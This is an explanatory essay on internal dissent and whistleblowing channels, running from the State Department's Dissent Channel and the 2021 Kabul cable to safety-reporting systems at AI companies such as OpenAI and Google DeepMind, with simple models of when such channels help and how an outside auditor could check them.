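The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, lets diplomats send a message disagreeing with foreign policy. The department's policy planners must pass it to senior officials, and somebody must reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, and his colleagues protested against America's silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and recalled Blood. When about 1,000 officials objected to President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

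In July 2021 about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul warned the State Department that the city could fall soon after American troops left, and urged it to speed up the evacuation. Kabul fell 33 days later, before the normal deadline for a reply. The secretary of state had read the message, but he didn't have to act on it, and the diplomats had no panel to weigh their evidence. The department also resisted giving the message to Congress, arguing that diplomats would stop writing frankly, and waited until 2023 to let some lawmakers read a redacted copy. That concern is a fair reason to protect the signatories' names, but a weaker reason to withhold the warning itself after Kabul had fallen.

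### Can a channel bury complaints?

The historian Hannah Gurman called the State Department's Dissent Channel "the other plumbers unit", after the team President Nixon set up to stop leaks. Gurman argued that the department created it partly to keep dissent internal. A company could use a reporting channel the same way. Employees would feel they had done their duty, and the company would learn who was unhappy and have time to prepare a defence, without removing the danger they had reported.

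The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that AIWI quotes, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act for the company. AIWI adds that OpenAI doesn't rule out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report. If it did, an employee who later sued could struggle to find out what managers said about the warning. This is a good reason for companies to have someone other than their lawyers receive reports, and for employees to get independent legal advice before making a serious one.

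AIWI also suggests, less convincingly, that reporting internally may raise the risk of retaliation. It cites research showing that people who reported internally make up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But if 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally, and employers punish internal and external reporters equally often, internal reporters will make up 95% of the cases even though reporting internally is no more dangerous.

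Whether a channel does more good than harm depends on how often the company acts on what it receives. Suppose 100 employees each know of a serious danger. Without a channel, 20 of them go to a regulator, who gets half of those dangers fixed, and the other 80 stay silent. With a channel, 60 tell the company, only five go to the regulator, and 35 stay silent. If the company fixes a share *f* of the dangers it hears about, the channel helps when

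60*f* + 2.5 > 10

which means when *f* is above 12.5%. So even a mediocre channel is better than none, but one that fixes fewer than one danger in eight leaves the public worse off than if it didn't exist. The numbers are invented, and a company may fix 50 cheap problems and bury the ten that would delay a launch, which are the ones that most need a regulator.

A company can take steps that make it difficult to contain complaints internally. It can let employees go to a regulator at any time, as OpenAI does, and remind them of this option when a deadline passes. Google DeepMind says its staff may go outside the company if it misses its deadlines. This is the right rule, but the Future of Life Institute gave Google no marks for prompt acknowledgement and two out of ten for timely feedback, so its graders may not have accepted the claim. A company can also publish how many safety reports it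 received and how many changed a decision, without describing any of them.

Those figures would be easy to flatter, so somebody independent should check them. An outside evaluator who already has a desk in the building could pick 30 closed safety reports at random and ask each reporter whether the company's summary matches what they said. If the company had misdescribed one report in ten, the chance of catching at least one would be

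1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

or 96%. Anonymous reporters could answer through the same system they used to report.
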